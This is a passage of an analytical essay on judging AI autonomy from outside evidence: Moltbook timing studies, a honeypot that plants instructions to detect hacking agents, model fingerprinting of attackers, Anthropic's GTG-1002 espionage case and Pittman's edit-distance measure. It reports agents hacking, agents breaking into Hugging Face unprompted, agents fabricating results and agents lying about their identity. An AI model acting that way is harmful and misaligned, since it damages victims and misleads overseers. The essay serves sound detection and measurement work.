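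The 15.3% figure has the opposite weakness, because regular timing is better evidence of automation than of autonomy. An owner could write "recruit members for your new religion" into an agent's instruction file and never touch it again. The agent would post on schedule and count as autonomous, although a person had chosen what it should do. Li notes that an owner could also schedule prompts at regular intervals to imitate a heartbeat.

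Elsewhere in the study, Li does treat machine-like timing as a sign of human control. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in the first ten days, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script. That interpretation is reasonable, but precise timing can come from either an agent acting alone or a person's script, and Li needed the volume and the coordination between accounts to tell which.

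The agent eudaemon_0, which Lewis studied closely, is a harder case. In eleven days it wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments, and some pairs of long comments were only thousandths of a second apart. Lewis argues that no human puppeteer could plausibly sustain this. But as with the Rathbun account, timing that suggests a program was posting doesn't show who chose the subject. According to Lewis, the agent mostly posted about trust between agents, and its job was to build a security tool for its user. This focus could have come from its own reading of the forum, from its instructions or from its user, and each could produce the same timestamps.

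Later researchers have been more cautious about classifying accounts as human or machine. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) studied 3,479 authors who posted on Moltbook during fifteen days in April and May. The busiest wrote 6,384 posts, an average of one every 3.4 minutes. Cha and Kim took such volume as evidence of automation, but they didn't classify the accounts and said they couldn't verify that every one was non-human.

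Li proposes a controlled experiment to supply the missing ground truth. Researchers could run a few hundred agents on a similar forum, prompt half of them at times typical of real owners, and leave the rest alone. They could then measure what share of the unprompted agents scored above 1 and what share of the prompted ones scored below 0.5. They could use these two error rates to correct the percentages for Moltbook, if its owners and agents behaved roughly like those in the experiment.

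## Cyberattacks: estimating how much an unseen agent did alone

Someone who uses an agent to break into computers, unlike the owner of an ordinary Moltbook agent, has good reason to hide both the agent and themselves. The owner of the targeted computer can see the requests and commands that arrive there, and the company that supplies the model can see what the attacker asked it to do, but neither can see the attacker's machines or the people using them.

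### A decoy server that tests its visitors

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks badly protected and has no legitimate users, so almost any visitor is suspicious. Most visitors are bots, simple programs that try the same fixed steps on one computer after another. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe a honeypot they built for Palisade Research, an AI safety research group, with two tests meant to identify AI agents among the visitors.

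The first test separates agents from bots by having the server display text with an instruction that a language model would tend to follow and a bot would ignore. The second test separates agents from people by measuring how fast the visitor responds. In laboratory trials, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read the text and type an answer. A visitor that passes the first test counts as a potential agent, and one that passes both counts as a confirmed agent.

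Speed is useful only in combination with the first test, because bots on the honeypot replied faster on average (0.67 seconds) than the laboratory agents (1.20 seconds).

In early 2025, Reworr and Volkov reported that the honeypot had recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents in about three months. A December 2025 copy of the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The latest count, in a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more than 21 million attempts by early 2026, still with 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed.

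### Eight detections in eight million attempts

If the first test wrongly flags one attempt in a million, it would produce about eight false alarms over 8,130,731 attempts. The first result was eight potential agents, so the honeypot could have recorded all of them even if no agent had visited it.

If four real agents had visited and the test had caught them all, it would have flagged about twelve visitors, two thirds of them false alarms. With one false alarm per 100 million attempts, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.08, and almost every detection would be real. Whether the eight detections were real agents therefore depends on an error rate that nobody has measured. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million attempts from known bots without a false alarm.

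One in a million may be too high an estimate of false alarms from bots, because a bot would have to do by accident what the text asked. People seem more likely to cause false alarms, since a curious intruder could read the text and play along. The second test should remove most of these people but few bots, because most bots also reply within 1.7 seconds. Together, the two tests therefore protect much better against mistaking a person for an agent than against mistaking a bot for one.

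One visitor passed the first test but responded at human speed, with a median of 4.3 seconds between commands and many intervals over ten seconds. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person who happened to comply, though possibly a slow agent. It could also have been a partly autonomous agent whose operator approved each command, but the tests have no category for that.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest using pauses to estimate human involvement, since an agent that stops at decision points may be waiting for an operator to review its work. A slow model or a busy server can also cause a pause, so this method has the same weakness as using posting regularity on Moltbook.

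The 1.7-second limit is probably out of date too. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes part of the record of a laboratory attack by an agent running on the newer model Kimi K3. In much of that excerpt, the agent's requests arrived roughly four to nine seconds apart, too slow to meet the limit. But most of those requests contained a paragraph of text, which no person could have composed and typed in that time. A limit that rises with the length of the reply would work better than a fixed one.

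Some of the visitors that passed both tests are still unclear cases. The one that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail had a median response time of 1.72 seconds, right at the limit, and only one of its 37 recorded responses was to the planted text.

The 14 detections also came from only seven internet addresses, six of them from two neighbouring addresses, so there may have been seven visitors or fewer. The total number of attempts isn't a count of attackers either, because a single address made 156,368 of them. Dividing 14 by 21 million therefore doesn't give the share of attackers who use agents, just as the share of supervised calls in Anthropic's sample didn't give the share of supervised deployments.

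Between December 2025 and early 2026, the honeypot recorded over 4 million further attempts and no new potential agents. At the earlier rate of 14 in 16.6 million, the expected number of detections in that period would be 3.7, and the chance of none would be about 2.5%. But if detections arrive in groups, with one group per address, the expected number of groups is 1.8 and the chance of none is about 16%, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

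Newer models may also have learned to recognise planted instructions. When Pasquini and colleagues planted text asking for the model's name, five recent models never gave their true name in 30 runs. But they sent 27 replies, and even a false name reveals that a language model is reading the text, so the first test might still work on some of these models.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues take the low count to suggest that autonomous hacking agents are not yet a significant force. The count is weak evidence for this, because the honeypot is an easy, low-value target. A group with a capable agent would probably aim it at a particular company, and the honeypot would not record that attack.

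Passing both tests is decent evidence of a visitor's autonomy over a single action, because no person had time to approve the reply. It doesn't show who chose the target or the goal. Reworr and Volkov also tried to get visitors to reveal their operators' instructions, which could have shown who chose both. This worked in 40% of laboratory trials but failed with the fast visitor.

### Identifying the model behind an attack

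Pasquini and colleagues tried to find out whether a visitor is an agent, and also which model and *harness* it uses. Harness is their name for the orchestration code around the model. Their decoy services offer fake credentials that an attacker would want, and the visitor must supply information to get them. For some decoys this includes the name of the model, and for some it also includes short written notes, whose wording can identify the model even if the stated name is false.

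With 15 candidate models, the method identified the right one in 90% to 92% of runs on the two decoys that used both kinds of evidence. Most of this accuracy came from the names agents gave, which identified the model in 88% to 90% of runs. Writing style alone identified it in 36% to 54%, compared with 7% for guessing. In a separate experiment, the researchers identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs, using details such as how long the harness waited for a slow response.

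Each agent received one of seven attack tasks, and accuracy barely changed when the researchers tested the method on a task or harness left out of its training data. But all the runs took place in a laboratory, and the correct model was always among the 15 candidates. The tests also covered only some of the most capable commercial models, because most of them refused the tasks.

The researchers then told six of the models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on the stated name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Pasquini and colleagues therefore suggest trusting a stated name only if the defender already has writing samples from that model, and relying on style otherwise. That raised accuracy on lying agents to 79%.

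The stricter rule can misidentify an agent whose model is not among the 15 candidates. In a small trial on the open internet, the decoys recorded an agent that the method identified as DeepSeek V4.1, which was not a candidate. If that identification relied on the name the agent gave, the stricter rule would have discarded the name and picked the most similar known model instead. There is no independent confirmation of which model the attacker used.

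Base rates affect this method as well. Suppose one model is behind 10 of 1,000 attacks. If the method is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the 14 other candidates, it would correctly label 9 of the 10 attacks but also attribute about 7 of the other 990 to the same model. Only about 56% of the attacks with that label would involve the model.

Identifying the model and harness helps a defender estimate capable autonomy, because the defender can run the same combination on test tasks and see what it can do alone. It doesn't show exercised autonomy, because two attackers could use the same model and harness while one approves every command and the other leaves the agent unsupervised. An attacker's own records would be much better evidence, but defenders rarely get them. Pasquini and colleagues mention a case from July 2026 in which Unit 42, a threat research team at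 the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the model and harness from logs and configuration files that the attacker had exposed by mistake.

### What Anthropic's 80 to 90% counts

A company that supplies the model can see much more of an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

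Anthropic says the AI executed about 80 to 90% of "tactical work" independently. Tactical work appears to mean the technical execution of the attack, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from surveying a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of what data to take. In its announcement, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025).

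The report also puts human involvement at 10 to 20% of "total effort". This range has a different denominator from the AI's range, which is a share of tactical work, although the two add up to 100%. If tactical work made up 90% of the total effort and the AI did 85% of it, with humans doing everything else, the AI's share of the total would be 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%. The human share would be about 23%, which is outside Anthropic's range.

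Anthropic bases its 80 to 90% estimate on the operation's speed, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It gives no formula and doesn't define a unit of work. However, its report includes two examples with times, which readers can use to calculate a human share.

| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a security flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
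| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

The upper end of these shares overlaps with Anthropic's 10 to 20%, but the middle of each range is only about 4% or 5%. Counting requests would make the human share even smaller. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, and six human decisions among 3,000 requests would be 0.2%. Anthropic may have included other human work, such as writing instructions or checking results. The 80 to 90% figure is best read as an informed estimate rather than a measurement.

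Anthropic argues that the speed of the requests proves the AI was working autonomously rather than assisting someone interactively. That speed rules out a person typing each request, but it doesn't show how much Claude decided, because the attackers had built software around it. According to the report, that software tracked the attack and managed the transitions between phases. If a human-written program chose each next step and Claude only carried it out, the requests would arrive just as fast.

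Anthropic also points out that Claude took in far more data than it produced as text, and takes this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information and not writing explanations for people. This is fairly good evidence of analysis, but writing a short summary for a human reader would produce the same imbalance. The report says that Claude did write summaries, which humans reviewed before approving which data to take.

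### Shares of actions and shares of decisions

Suppose an agent performs 900 of the 1,000 actions in an attack, and humans perform the other 100. Ten decisions set the course of the attack, such as which organisation to target and when to stop, and humans make five of them. The agent therefore performs 90% of the actions and makes 50% of the decisions.

Both percentages are correct. If humans had made all ten decisions, the share of actions could still be 90%, so we can't tell from that figure alone who directed the attack. Like Meakin's share for robots, the share of actions also rises if an investigator divides the agent's actions more finely. The share of decisions doesn't depend on how actions are divided, but someone still has to judge which decisions determined how the attack went, and counting more minor ones would change the result.

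Anthropic's percentage resembles the share of actions. To estimate the share of decisions, an investigator would need to know how many course-setting decisions Claude made, in addition to the four to six human decision points that Anthropic reports. If humans made six decisions and Claude made two of similar importance, Claude's share was 25%. If Claude made 24, its share was 80%. Claude did make some choices that could matter a great deal, such as which stolen credentials to try on which systems, but the report doesn't count them.

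The word "campaign" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic uses it for both the whole operation and the attack on one target. If each of 30 targets required four to six human decisions, humans made up to 180 decisions in total, although many of the attacks probably ended before reaching every decision point.

The approvals show that the group limited the autonomy it granted the agent. If nobody had answered at a decision point, the agent should have stopped there, however many actions it had already performed alone. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the human role was probably closest to approver, one level below full autonomy.

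Legitimate work is often divided in a similar way. In Anthropic's later study of ordinary Claude Code sessions, Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, while users made most of the planning decisions. The two studies used different methods, so the match with the lower end of the range for GTG-1002 may be a coincidence. Still, the later study suggests that doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work isn't by itself a sign of unusually high autonomy.

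These shares cover only what the provider can see, and Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. If humans in the example with 1,000 actions performed another 500 with other tools, the agent's share would be 900/1,500, or 60%. Humans quite likely did some unseen work in the GTG-1002 case, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and Anthropic says the attackers had to validate its results carefully. Another company's model could also have done unseen work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention attacks on Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers combined Claude with OpenAI models, so each provider would have seen only part of what the AI did.

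### Doubts about the GTG-1002 account

Outside researchers' most serious complaint was the lack of published technical evidence. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations can search for in their own records. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called the account "made up".

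Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied in the same CyberScoop article that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and hadn't wanted to make them public. That is a reasonable way to warn likely victims, but it doesn't help other readers check the account. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but shared some of the concerns about transparency.

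Indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' IP addresses, would mainly help establish that the attacks took place. An organisation that found one of these addresses in its logs would know that someone had connected from it, but not whether Claude or a person had chosen the commands. Testing the 80 to 90% figure would require transcripts, or at least counts of actions and human messages, along with the rules used to count them.

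The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's report with an earlier one by the security firm Volexity, which, unlike Anthropic, published indicators. Volexity concluded with high confidence that another group was using language models because the group made nonsensical decisions, worked fast and ran varied campaigns. It warned that no single piece of evidence could settle the matter. Volexity's claim that the group used AI at all is also easier to support from outside than a claim about what percentage of the work AI did.

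Other critics doubted that the AI could have done so much. Dan Tentler, a security specialist interviewed by Ars Technica, asked why models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to deal with flattery, refusals and nonsense. Anthropic's own report partly answers this. It describes frequent exaggeration and some fabricated results, so the AI could have performed 90% of the actions while doing many of them badly.

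Ars Technica also noted that only a small number of the attacks succeeded and asked whether more human involvement would have worked better. This is a good objection to the claim that the AI made the group more effective. It is a weaker objection to the claim about autonomy, because an agent can work without human help and still fail. But Molina's definition requires the agent to fulfil the request, so most of the attacks wouldn't count as autonomous hacking under it.

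Tentler's doubt has become less persuasive. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, able to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended. Wijk and colleagues found that in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to. These cases make it more plausible that an agent could do most of the technical work in an attack, but they involve later models and don't show how much Claude did alone for GTG-1002.

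Later references to the case also provide little independent support. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has an entry on the campaign, but the entry cites the same source for every technique it lists. Mittelsteadt and colleagues repeat Anthropic's percentage without recalculating it.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others would pool evidence about such attacks. For GTG-1002, investigators could match the times of Claude's actions with the commands in the victims' logs. Commands with no matching action would suggest work done outside Claude, perhaps by a person or another program. The investigators still wouldn't see what the operators discussed before entering a target, so they would miss part of the human contribution.

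## Pittman's proposal: a level of autonomy from observed actions alone

Pittman designed a measure of autonomy for observers who have only sensor data about what a machine does, such as a soldier who sees an unfamiliar vehicle on a road and has no logs, test apparatus or help from its owner. The measure compares the machine's actions with a record of how people perform the same manoeuvre and converts the difference into a level of autonomy. In principle, it can be used without knowing the machine's goal or internal state.

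### From test cases to autonomy

Pittman took the idea of comparing sequences of actions from research on testing driverless cars. In *Observation based creation of minimal test suites for autonomous vehicles*, Wolschke, Kuhn and colleagues (2017) used recorded traffic situations as the specification for a system that learns from data. They categorised the behaviour of other road users, turned it into test cases, and compared abstract descriptions of the cases to avoid running near-duplicates. They demonstrated the approach on an overtaking assistant combined with adaptive cruise control.

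By Pittman's account, the comparison used an edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of symbols into another, so "cat" and "cart" are 1 apart. If *D*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the first *i* symbols of one sequence and the first *j* symbols of the other, then

*D*(*i*, *j*) = min{ *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c* },

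where *c* is 0 if the two latest symbols match and 1 if they don't. The calculation starts from *D*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. The variant that Pittman attributes to Wolschke and colleagues, called Damerau-Levenshtein, also counts swapping two neighbouring symbols as a single edit.

In test design, a large distance between two test cases means that they are different enough to be worth keeping both. Pittman acknowledges that this distance isn't a measure of autonomy, but then uses a system's distance from human behaviour as one. The less a system's actions resemble a person's, the higher its autonomy rating.

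### Scoring a left turn

The measure needs a lookup table of human behaviour. Pittman's example describes a turn by its direction, velocity, duration and angle. Each kind of action needs its own table, and a table for cars wouldn't work for drones. The level of autonomy is

*L* ≡ *ε*( Σ*H*ₐ , Σ*O*ₐ ),

where *H*ₐ is the human actions, *O*ₐ the observed actions and *ε* the edit distance. The sums run over the time steps of the observation and appear to mean joining the actions together in order.

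In a simplified left turn, a human driver slows, signals, turns and accelerates, which an observer could write as S G T A. The observed car does everything except signal, which gives S T A. Inserting G turns the second sequence into the first, so the distance is 1. Pittman then converts scores into levels.

| Score | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|
| 0.0–1.9 | 1 |
| 2.0–2.9 | 2 |
| 3.0–3.9 | 3 |
| 4.0–4.9 | 4 |
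| 5.0–5.9 | 5 |

The car is therefore at level 1. Pittman treats this level as a minimum because an observer can't tell from a machine's actions the most it could do. A car seen making one simple turn may be able to drive across a continent.

But any score of 0 or above gives at least level 1, even when the system is an ordinary car whose human driver follows the table perfectly. The SAE scale puts such a car at level 0. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from a low score, and the measure is useful only if its high scores are right.

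### The algorithm as written

Pittman also sets out the procedure as an algorithm:

1. During observation, the program looks up each action in the human table. It records the action if it is there and ignores it otherwise.
2. When observation ends, the program checks whether the observed set of actions is the same as the human set.
3. If the sets match, the program computes the edit distance.

The car that didn't signal fails the check in step 2, so it gets no score. Pittman added the check believing the distance calculation would fail without it, but edit distance works on sequences with different symbols.

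Step 1 also discards the behaviour that least resembles a human's. If a car with unusual wheels slides sideways into a parking space, the program ignores that action because no table of human driving contains it. The program also ignores the speed and angle of a turn, because it checks only whether an action occurred.

The algorithm can then detect only differences in order and repetition. If a car signals before it slows, which is good driving, its sequence is G S T A instead of S G T A. The plain edit distance between the two is 2, which gives level 2, but the Damerau-Levenshtein distance is 1, which gives level 1.

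Pittman says the algorithm is a loose illustration and not a design for working software, so these faults shouldn't count too heavily against the proposal. An engineer could remove the check and give unfamiliar actions their own symbols, and the turn without a signal would then score 1, as intended.

Under this formula, the distance can grow with the length of observation even if the car's behaviour doesn't change. If the car makes five left turns without signalling, the distance is 5 and the car reaches level 5. Ten such turns give a distance of 10, which is off the scale. Dividing by the number of human actions would fix this, since one turn would give 1/4 and ten turns 10/40, which are both 0.25. But the levels would then need new boundaries, and there are no data to base them on.

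The score also depends on how finely the table divides an action, as Meakin's count of environment changes does. If the table lists switching the indicator on and switching it off separately, one forgotten signal counts as two edits and the car rises to level 2.

A harder problem is choosing which human sequence to use for the comparison. Suppose a car slows, turns into a driveway, stops and backs out again. Its actions may exactly match the human sequence for turning around, but they are several edits away from the one for finding the next street. The observer has to guess the car's goal to choose between these sequences, so the measure still depends on the goal.

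### Does unlike a human mean autonomous?

Pittman gives little argument for the premise that less human-like behaviour indicates more autonomy. A plausible argument is that if a person controls a machine, its behaviour should show traces of human habits, so their absence would suggest that nobody is in control.

People can sometimes detect such traces. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022), passengers judged after each stretch of road whether a person or an AI had been driving. When the AI drove, their ratings of how human the driver seemed were significantly below chance. They could therefore tell the difference, though the AI fooled them in some trials.

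In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) had the same humanoid robot press buttons in a shared task, controlled either by a computer program or remotely by a person in another room. Participants recognised the human operator more often than chance, but the program also passed as human. Its reaction times stayed within the human range, although they weren't distributed like a human's.

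In *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022), human judges who only watched videos also couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an AI agent was moving through a video game.

*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the most relevant experiment. Volunteers in a simulator drove straight across a junction without traffic lights while another car turned left in front of them. Either a person behind a curtain or a system built around a language model controlled the other car. Over 44 trials, the volunteers identified the driver correctly 57% of the time, which wasn't meaningfully better than guessing. They rated the naturalness of the system's driving 3.9 out of 5 and the person's 4.1.

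The sample is too small to show that drivers can't tell the difference. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 72%. But even at 72%, the volunteers would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, despite having watched the whole encounter, which contains much more information than a string of four symbols.

A system that learns by imitating people is therefore a serious problem for the measure. The better it imitates them, the closer its score gets to 0, even though nobody is controlling it. Because the score is a minimum, "at least level 1" would still be true of this system, but an observer couldn't use it to work out whether anyone was in control.

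The measure can also make the opposite mistake and rate a car too high, which makes its claimed minimum false. A remote driver turning left over a slow connection may have to keep stopping until the picture catches up. The car slows, stops, turns, stops, turns, stops, turns and accelerates. With P for a stop, the sequence is S P T P T P T A. Turning S G T A into this takes one substitution and four insertions, so the distance is 5. The measure would therefore rate the car at least level 5, full autonomy, even though a person made every decision.

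Some people online used much the same premise to judge Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, in December 2025. The robot was handing out water bottles at a company event in Miami. According to *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), it knocked some bottles off a desk, moved both hands up towards its head and fell backwards. They thought the gesture was that of a remote operator removing a virtual reality headset.

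Their suspicion was reasonable, because people had apparently controlled some of the Optimus robots at a Tesla event the year before. But Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Tesla had also trained its robots with workers wearing motion-capture suits and headsets. A robot that learned from such recordings could conceivably have copied the gesture with no operator present. The cause of the fall is unknown, and we can't determine it from the movement alone. At the earlier event, one robot had said that a human was assisting it, which was much better evidence than its movements.

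### Attempts to repair the premise

One fix would be to compare the machine with many human sequences and use the distance to the nearest one. Many people forget to signal, so the turn without a signal would probably score 0. This would stop the measure from treating ordinary human variation as autonomy. It wouldn't help with the imitator, whose score would still be close to 0, or with the remote driver, because few people at the wheel would stop and start the way the remote driver does.

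The opposite premise, that a closer resemblance to people means more autonomy, also fails. It would give the imitator a high score, but the highest score would go to a car driven by a person.

Every formula that uses only the sequence of actions has the same difficulty as edit distance. If a remote operator and a piece of software can produce exactly the same sequence, the formula must give both the same score. Behaviour can still make one explanation more likely than the other, but to estimate how much, the observer needs to know how often each kind of controller produces that behaviour.

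For example, recordings of one model of car might show the stop-and-start turn in 30% of turns by remote drivers and 3% of turns by the software. An observer who initially thought both equally likely, and then saw such a turn, should put the probability of a remote driver at 30/33, or about 91%. The odd behaviour is evidence of human control here, the opposite of what the premise predicts.

This method is sound, but it replaces the human table with recordings of machines with known controllers. The car's maker may have such recordings, but a soldier looking at an unfamiliar vehicle probably doesn't. A software update could also change the frequencies without any visible sign.

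The premise holds in one narrow form, because some actions are too fast for a person. If a car brakes a twentieth of a second after a child steps into the road, that is good evidence that software chose to brake, for the same reason that a quick, relevant reply to the honeypot's planted text was evidence of an AI agent. But it is evidence about that action only, since many cars with human drivers have automatic emergency brakes, and the person may have been making every other decision. The measure would miss even this evidence, because it records that the car braked but not how quickly.

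An observer who can block a vehicle's radio link has a better way to check for a remote driver. If the vehicle completes a complicated route anyway, no one was steering it remotely while the link was blocked. It could still be following a route that a person had programmed, though, and blocking the link goes beyond observation alone.

### Limits and later work

Pittman admits that the measure depends on good sensors and on software that can combine their data, and that it assumes the observer uses the same kind of instrument in the field as for the human table. A camera and a radar might divide the same turn into different actions.

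Pittman also warns that the measure is vulnerable to biased and possibly adversarial data. This matters a great deal for military uses because the observer would be easy to mislead. An owner who knows the table can make an autonomous vehicle score 0 by having it follow the human sequence exactly or, to seem more advanced, can reach level 5 by having a remote driver add five pointless stops.

The measure covers only actions with a recorded human equivalent. A drone hovering for an hour has no obvious equivalent, and neither does a software agent sending several requests a second. Even when an equivalent exists, the score can be misleading. A person might well respond to a rejected code contribution with an angry blog post, so the Rathbun agent's actions would look quite human, except that it was active for 59 hours without a break for sleep. Pittman suggests that a more general function, perhaps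 with help from generative AI, could eventually replace the fixed tables.

Pittman reports no experiment and no scores for real machines, so there is no evidence that the five bands correspond to the SAE levels. Nobody appears to have published a test or an extension of the measure since, although one may exist in a little-known venue.

No other proposal appears to give a general level of autonomy from outside observation alone. Li's timing method for Moltbook and the honeypot's two tests use only outside evidence, but they sort accounts or visitors into categories and apply to particular settings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes earlier work that infers from behaviour whether a system is an agent or "just a device", which is a different question from whether a human is directing it.

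The later measure closest to Pittman's is probably the one Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*. They score autonomy task by task from three kinds of interaction: others delegating a task to the system, the system consulting someone before it continues, and the two working on a task together. They call these interactions observable and don't try to infer autonomy from the system's internal reasoning. But an evaluator has to record the interactions as they happen, so the measure, like Meakin's, misses any help that isn't recorded.

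Unlike Pittman, Trumpler and colleagues tested their score, using a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which companies along a supply chain order stock from each other. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, which they take as a sign that autonomy is separate from capability. A score that measured nothing would also be weakly linked to costs. However, companies further from the customer did better with more autonomy and those nearer did worse, so the score probably captures something.

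Comparing sequences of actions may still be useful for other purposes. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for AI agents, argues that people are too slow and subjective to interpret long action sequences at scale, and calls for automated ways to find and compare patterns in them. Edit distance could help. For instance, an operator could use it to compare a delivery robot's routes before and after a software update. A large distance would be a good reason to look more closely at what had changed, whatever it implied about autonomy.

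A company with both remote drivers and driving software could test Pittman's premise with little effort. It knows whether a person or the software was in control on each turn, so it could compute the distances for a few thousand turns of each kind. If the two sets largely overlapped, or if the remote drivers scored higher, the premise would be false for those cars.

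## Unknown goals: what behaviour can reveal about them

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a parcel at the back door of a house. If the customer asked for the back door, the robot successfully followed her instruction. If she asked for the front door, it failed, either because of a navigation error or because its software selected the back door to keep the parcel dry. A neighbour who sees only the delivery cannot tell which of these happened.

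Meakin's share and Seth's G-autonomy can be calculated without knowing a system's goal, so not knowing it mostly affects how to interpret the results. Researchers have proposed several ways to infer a system's goal from its behaviour, but all of them require assumptions that an observer in the field may not be able to make or experiments they may not be able to run.

### Pursuing a goal and choosing one

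Goal-directedness, the extent to which a system's behaviour serves some goal, is different from autonomy. A chess program is strongly goal-directed and has a lot of autonomy over its moves, but it has no autonomy over its goal of checkmate, which its programmers chose and it can't replace.

An observer who has shown that a system pursues a goal still has to find out who chose the goal and who is choosing the actions. For example, if someone secretly enters a grandmaster's moves through a chess program's account, the play is still goal-directed, but the program has no autonomy. A program that plays random legal moves unattended has autonomy, but its play is not goal-directed.

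### Why any goal fits any behaviour

Inferring a goal from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, expressed as a numerical reward, and produces behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can't identify the goal. The paper is about human preferences, but its argument applies to any system whose competence is unknown. The argument has four steps.

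A system's behaviour depends on a hidden reward function *R* and a hidden planner *p*. The reward function gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner is the system's way of turning rewards into actions, including all its skills and biases. Together they produce the policy *π*, which is what the system does in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*.

For any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to *π*. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation, so watching it for longer wouldn't help identify its reward function.

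Third, preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. For a chess program that wins most of its games, the possible explanations include these:

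| Supposed goal | Supposed way of choosing moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Picks the best move it can find for its goal |
| To lose | Picks the worst move it can find for its goal |
| None | Plays the same moves whatever the goal |
| To play exactly the moves it plays | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the moves it plays | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |

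All five explanations predict the same games. The last three are the absurd pairs, and they need little more than a description of the moves. The second reverses both parts of the first. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). The reversal adds very little to the length of the program, so an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether the system is trying to win or to lose.

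Fourth, the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it also has to specify how the system falls short of its goal. For a person, this would include how much an irrelevant number changes what they would pay for chocolate, and how much it changes what they would pay for wine. A preference for simpler explanations would therefore probably favour the absurd ones.

This last step is the least secure. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with qualitative evidence, such as disagreement between cultures about what is rational. A chess program's goal and search method might fit into a short program. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but simplicity still wouldn't be a reason to prefer it.

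The argument is a strong objection to the view that enough observation will eventually show what a system's goal is, but it doesn't show that guesses about goals are usually wrong. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

One common assumption is that the system is noisily rational, meaning that it picks better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the chess program that wants to lose but keeps winning. But the assumption can mislead an observer if the system makes the same mistake repeatedly. If a delivery robot with a faulty map always takes a long detour past a school, an observer who assumes noisy rationality would conclude that the robot wants to pass the school.

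Independent knowledge of the system's competence would help. A developer who has tested how well the robot finds short routes on other maps would be more likely to suspect an error than a neighbour at the window who hasn't seen those tests.

Access to the system's internal state can also help distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing confidently. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better.

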